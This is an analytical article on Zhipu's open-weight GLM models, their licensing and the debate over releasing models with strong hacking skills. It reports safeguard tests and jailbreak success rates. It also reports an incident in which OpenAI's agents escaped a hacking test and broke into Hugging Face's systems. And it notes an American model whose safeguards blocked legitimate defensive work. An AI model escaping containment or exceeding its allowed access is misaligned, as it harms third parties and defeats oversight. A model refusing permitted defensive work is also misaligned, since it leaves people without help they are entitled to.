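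DeepSeek can also borrow from Zhipu. Like DeepSeek's models, GLM-5 drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them, a method that neither company invented. Zhipu changed how the model learns to draft and published the change. In Zhipu's own test, GLM-5 produced an average of 2.76 tokens per step, against 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Such exchanges save a lot of computing for a laboratory short of chips, but they save its rivals just as much, so they help Chinese developers as a group more than they help Zhipu compete with DeepSeek.

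Alibaba publishes many Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but keeps the weights of its largest, the Max series, and sells hosted access to them. The smaller models bring developers to Qwen and to Alibaba's cloud, while no other company can offer its best model at a lower price. Alibaba also profits from Zhipu's openness. By July 2026 its cloud salespeople were recommending GLM-5.2 to customers. It is also one of Zhipu's investors, according to a report on GLM-4.5 by the news site The Decoder. Zhipu gives its flagship away without a comparable cloud business to support it.

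### What the licence can take credit for

GLM came on much the same terms as DeepSeek and the open Qwen models, so the MIT License gave Zhipu no advantage over them. It did let American hosts offer GLM, so customers who would never have sent data to Beijing could use it. A closed GLM-4.5 would probably have lost those customers to DeepSeek or Qwen, whatever its quality.

Once GLM was available, quality seems to have mattered most. A marketing professional told 36Kr that many overseas customers tried GLM-5.2 and found it better overall than DeepSeek V4. Revenue growth fits this. Zhipu kept the same licence from April 2025 until GLM-5.3, but as the models improved, hosted revenue rose from RMB 29 million in the first half of 2025 to about 161 million in the second half and 825 million in the following half-year.

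In August 2026, Zhipu put GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, on the marketplace OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode before releasing it under its own name. The model appeared anonymously as Ox-Alpha, and within a week it was the most-used model on both, although users knew neither its maker nor its licence. Such anonymous trials are usually free, however, so price as well as quality may explain its popularity.

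Low prices clearly helped GLM-4.5 against Claude. They explain less of the growth in 2026, when Zhipu doubled its average price and use of its hosted models still rose more than fortyfold. Reports differ on how cheap Zhipu remained. In June, Chang put the Coding Plan at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium tiers, while 36氪 reported in *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026) that overseas subscriptions were approaching the price of Claude Code in the first quarter. They may have been comparing different tiers.

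The American restrictions are the hardest factor to measure. They cut foreign users off from a leading competitor the day before GLM-5.2 came out, which would have helped Zhipu even if the model had been closed. Open weights also assured those users that nobody could cut them off again, but left them free to switch to another model. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 replaced GLM-5.2 as the top-ranked open model after about a month.

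## Whether near-frontier agentic models should be released this way

The terms that let American firms host GLM-4.5 also let anyone else run it for any purpose, without Zhipu seeing how they use it. Critics object most to such releases when the model is agentic and near-frontier, meaning within about a year of the strongest available. Most of the public evidence on this question concerns hacking.

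### What a developer gives up by publishing

Britain's AI Security Institute says in its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that a company that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the control it has when it hosts the model. The company can no longer ban a customer or repair the safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies of the model and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. The institute calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

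Filters on the company's servers don't apply to copies of the model that people download and run elsewhere. Those copies still tend to refuse harmful requests, because the model learned to do so in training, but further training can remove this tendency.

Agentic skill makes all this more serious. Someone who reads about an attack still has to carry it out, whereas an agent can attempt it, read the error message and try again for hours, and one person can run many agents at once. So the old defense of open chatbots, that their answers were already on the web, is weaker for agents. The people harmed may also have had no say in the release. A firm that builds on GLM accepts the risks along with the benefits, but a criminal could use GLM to steal records from a hospital that never agreed to those risks.

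One reply is that openness brings scrutiny, as both the GLM-130B paper and Tang Jie have argued, and government testing partly supports this. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so it didn't need Zhipu's permission or service. AISI also says that some of its safety research requires access to weights. But testers who find a dangerous ability in a published model can only warn people about it.

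### What Zhipu tested and what it promised

The only safety test in the *GLM-4.5* report is SafetyBench, the multiple-choice exam on which the model scored 89.9%. The model scored 91.0% on illegal activities but only 77.4% on unfairness and bias, which Zhipu says it is still working on. None of the exam's seven categories, which range from mental health to privacy, covers what the model does with a terminal or a browser, although Zhipu built it to use both.

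Zhipu had promised more than this in May 2024, when it was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu had not published one when it released GLM-4.5 that July.

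The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, gave Zhipu an F in its AI Safety Index in July 2025 and a D that December. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, also got a D in December.

By June 2026 Zhipu had a much stronger model, GLM-5.2, but had published little more about safety. CAISI noted that the company had reported no results of its own from tests of the model's hacking ability or safeguards.

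### What government testers found in July 2026

CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Zhipu published the weights. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that February.

The safeguards worked only when a request was openly malicious. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 such requests CAISI gave it, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that turns a software flaw into a working attack. This problem is hard for any developer to solve, because a security team testing its own software makes much the same request. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models. It did better at resisting hijacking, in which someone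 hides instructions in an email or document to take over another person's agent. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded.

The British institute found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of four months before. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. A full run cost an estimated $46, against $85 for the Claude model. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

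The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. However, the institute thinks its set-up slightly underestimated what open models can do.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon did better. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The strongest American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

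Moonshot had offered hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two governments released their findings on 23 July, so outsiders had results while the model could still be recalled. Zhipu followed a similar sequence in August.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. By Zixuan Li's account, the company had previously been publishing within hours of finishing training. The model card for *GLM-5.3* says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu planned to use the delay to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

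The model card calls the new ability "emergent", which is only partly right. Axios reported that Zhipu had specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a more precise account, in which Zhipu set out to make the model better at finding flaws and it also became much better at exploiting them.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
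|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built in the six-hour test, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

These figures come from the model card, which labels the Claude column Fable 5, while eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the same scores to the related Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is about ten tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, which is too small to mean much. The improvement in building exploits is far larger, though GLM-5.3 is still well behind both American models.

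Outside testers have confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, ranked it first among open-weight models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In April, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Four months later, Zhipu was about to publish a model with nearly the same score on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview, which CAISI had measured at 57.2%.

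On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in *The Defender's Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name GLM-5.3 but linked to its launch page. OpenAI sells a competing product, and Brockman spends much of the post telling companies to adopt tools like OpenAI's. His warning is still consistent with Zhipu's own scores.

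Zhipu presented the model as a help to defenders. In a post on X quoted by Axios, the company argued that a world full of open targets also needs "an open shield". It said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

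Zhipu released the weights on 28 August. It said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's hacking skills (凤凰网 (2026), in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*). The German writer Patrick Cornelißen thought outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved (Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*). Some evidence came a month later, when five Anthropic researchers reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and never got past those of the protected Claude models (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic is a competitor and chose the tests, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the British and American testers had already found much the same weakness in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

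### The licence condition for large hosting firms

GLM-5.3 came with its own licence, which follows the MIT text almost word for word and adds one condition. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, a company must pass a Zhipu security review before any commercial use if it sells others direct access to models and it and its affiliates have had more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve consecutive months. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. Companies that build the model into a product for end users are exempt, as are those that merely pass requests on to another host.

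This may have a safety justification. The largest cloud companies could make GLM-5.3 available to a great many people, and they have the staff and systems to monitor what customers do with it. Reviewers could require them to do that monitoring.

As a safety measure, though, the condition is poorly targeted. A host with $9 billion in revenue and no monitoring and a criminal with a private copy are both exempt from review. The companies above the threshold, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, are among the best equipped to prevent misuse. Zhipu also released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the ordinary MIT License.

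The commercial case for the condition is much stronger. A company that can refuse permission on grounds it chooses has bargaining power when it negotiates revenue-sharing agreements like those Zhipu has signed with large cloud companies. The condition probably helps Zhipu's income more than it improves security.

### How much one more release adds

If attackers already have comparable tools, publishing another model does little extra harm. Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that by June 2026, the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) believed it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious actors. The smallest compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 GB, and Cornelißen similarly argued that anyone with a machine that large could have afforded a $20 subscription to a hosted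 model.

But the subscription provider monitors use and can cut the customer off, as Cornelißen acknowledged. An attacker who wants to avoid that has to choose among the open models already released. The added risk of GLM-5.3 therefore depends more on how much better it is than the previous best open model than on how close it comes to the best closed one. The improvement was large. Kimi K3 had scored 32% on ExploitBench in the joint government test, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Zhipu's test. DeepLearning.AI took Kimi K3's weak results as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat", but those results are weak evidence about a model that scores so much higher.

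Zhipu could answer that another company would soon have published something similar. That is probably true, so holding back GLM-5.3 would have gained defenders months at most. But those months matter. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which people with access to the strongest closed systems can find and fix flaws. If every developer publishes because a competitor would do so anyway, defenders get less of that time.

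A government could restrict releases by law, but only within its jurisdiction. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues for restricting Chinese models, while conceding that users can inspect open weights and run them entirely on American hardware. Such restrictions could keep American companies from using GLM, but they wouldn't stop an attacker elsewhere from downloading it. Beijing could do more to limit what Chinese developers publish, but Xi Jinping has called for more open source.

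### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The best evidence that open release helps defenders comes from Hugging Face, the site where Zhipu publishes its weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, using previously unknown flaws and leaked passwords. Hugging Face first turned to an American model for help, but the model's safeguards made it useless for the work, so the company used GLM-5.2. According to Fortune (2026), when a reporter asked Brockman whether this concerned him, he did not answer directly and spoke of the importance of putting such tools in defenders' hands.

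The attacker in this case was a closed model under its own maker's supervision, with no malicious user involved. Keeping weights private did not prevent the breach, and safeguards on another closed model hindered the response. Running an open model also let Hugging Face keep sensitive material on its own machines.

OpenAI's solution is to approve defenders in advance, and Brockman advised companies to apply for its trusted-access programme before they need it. The think tank ORF Middle East objects that nobody can predict the next target, and concludes that spreading capable open models is itself a security priority. Small organisations without a security team are the least likely to have applied. They are also unlikely to have a server large enough for GLM-5.2, so in an emergency they would need a host willing to run it for them.

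Vetted access has nevertheless led to the discovery of more vulnerabilities than Zhipu has reported from its own models. Anthropic says the organisations it admitted to Mythos Preview found over 10,000, before attackers had anything comparable. Defenders can therefore get much of the benefit before a model is published, at least if an American company chooses to admit them. Everyone else, including foreign users whom a US directive might cut off, depends on open models.

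GLM-5.3 is relatively stronger at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which helps defenders somewhat. But defenders still have to write a fix and persuade people to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched system. Open models probably help a well-staffed company at least as much as they help its attackers. The balance looks worse for the many organisations that are slow to update their software.

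### Whether testing before release can be enough

Tests before release measure a model as its maker finished it, but others can train it further. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June. Two months later GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model, scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench, and Zhipu says every gain came from later training. A few outsiders have comparable skill and computing power, and the June tests could not have measured what they might make of GLM-5.2.

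A developer can instead try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. This should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because someone who wants the missing skill has to teach it to the model. But a model that is very good at writing and understanding software will probably be fairly good at breaking it, whatever its developers leave out, and defenders also lose any skill the developers remove.

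Testing is still worth doing, as long as a bad result can change the decision to release. On 14 August Zhipu announced both the safety evaluation and a two-week schedule for releasing the weights, before it could know the results. Under the Seoul commitments, it should also have said in advance which results would lead it to keep the weights private.
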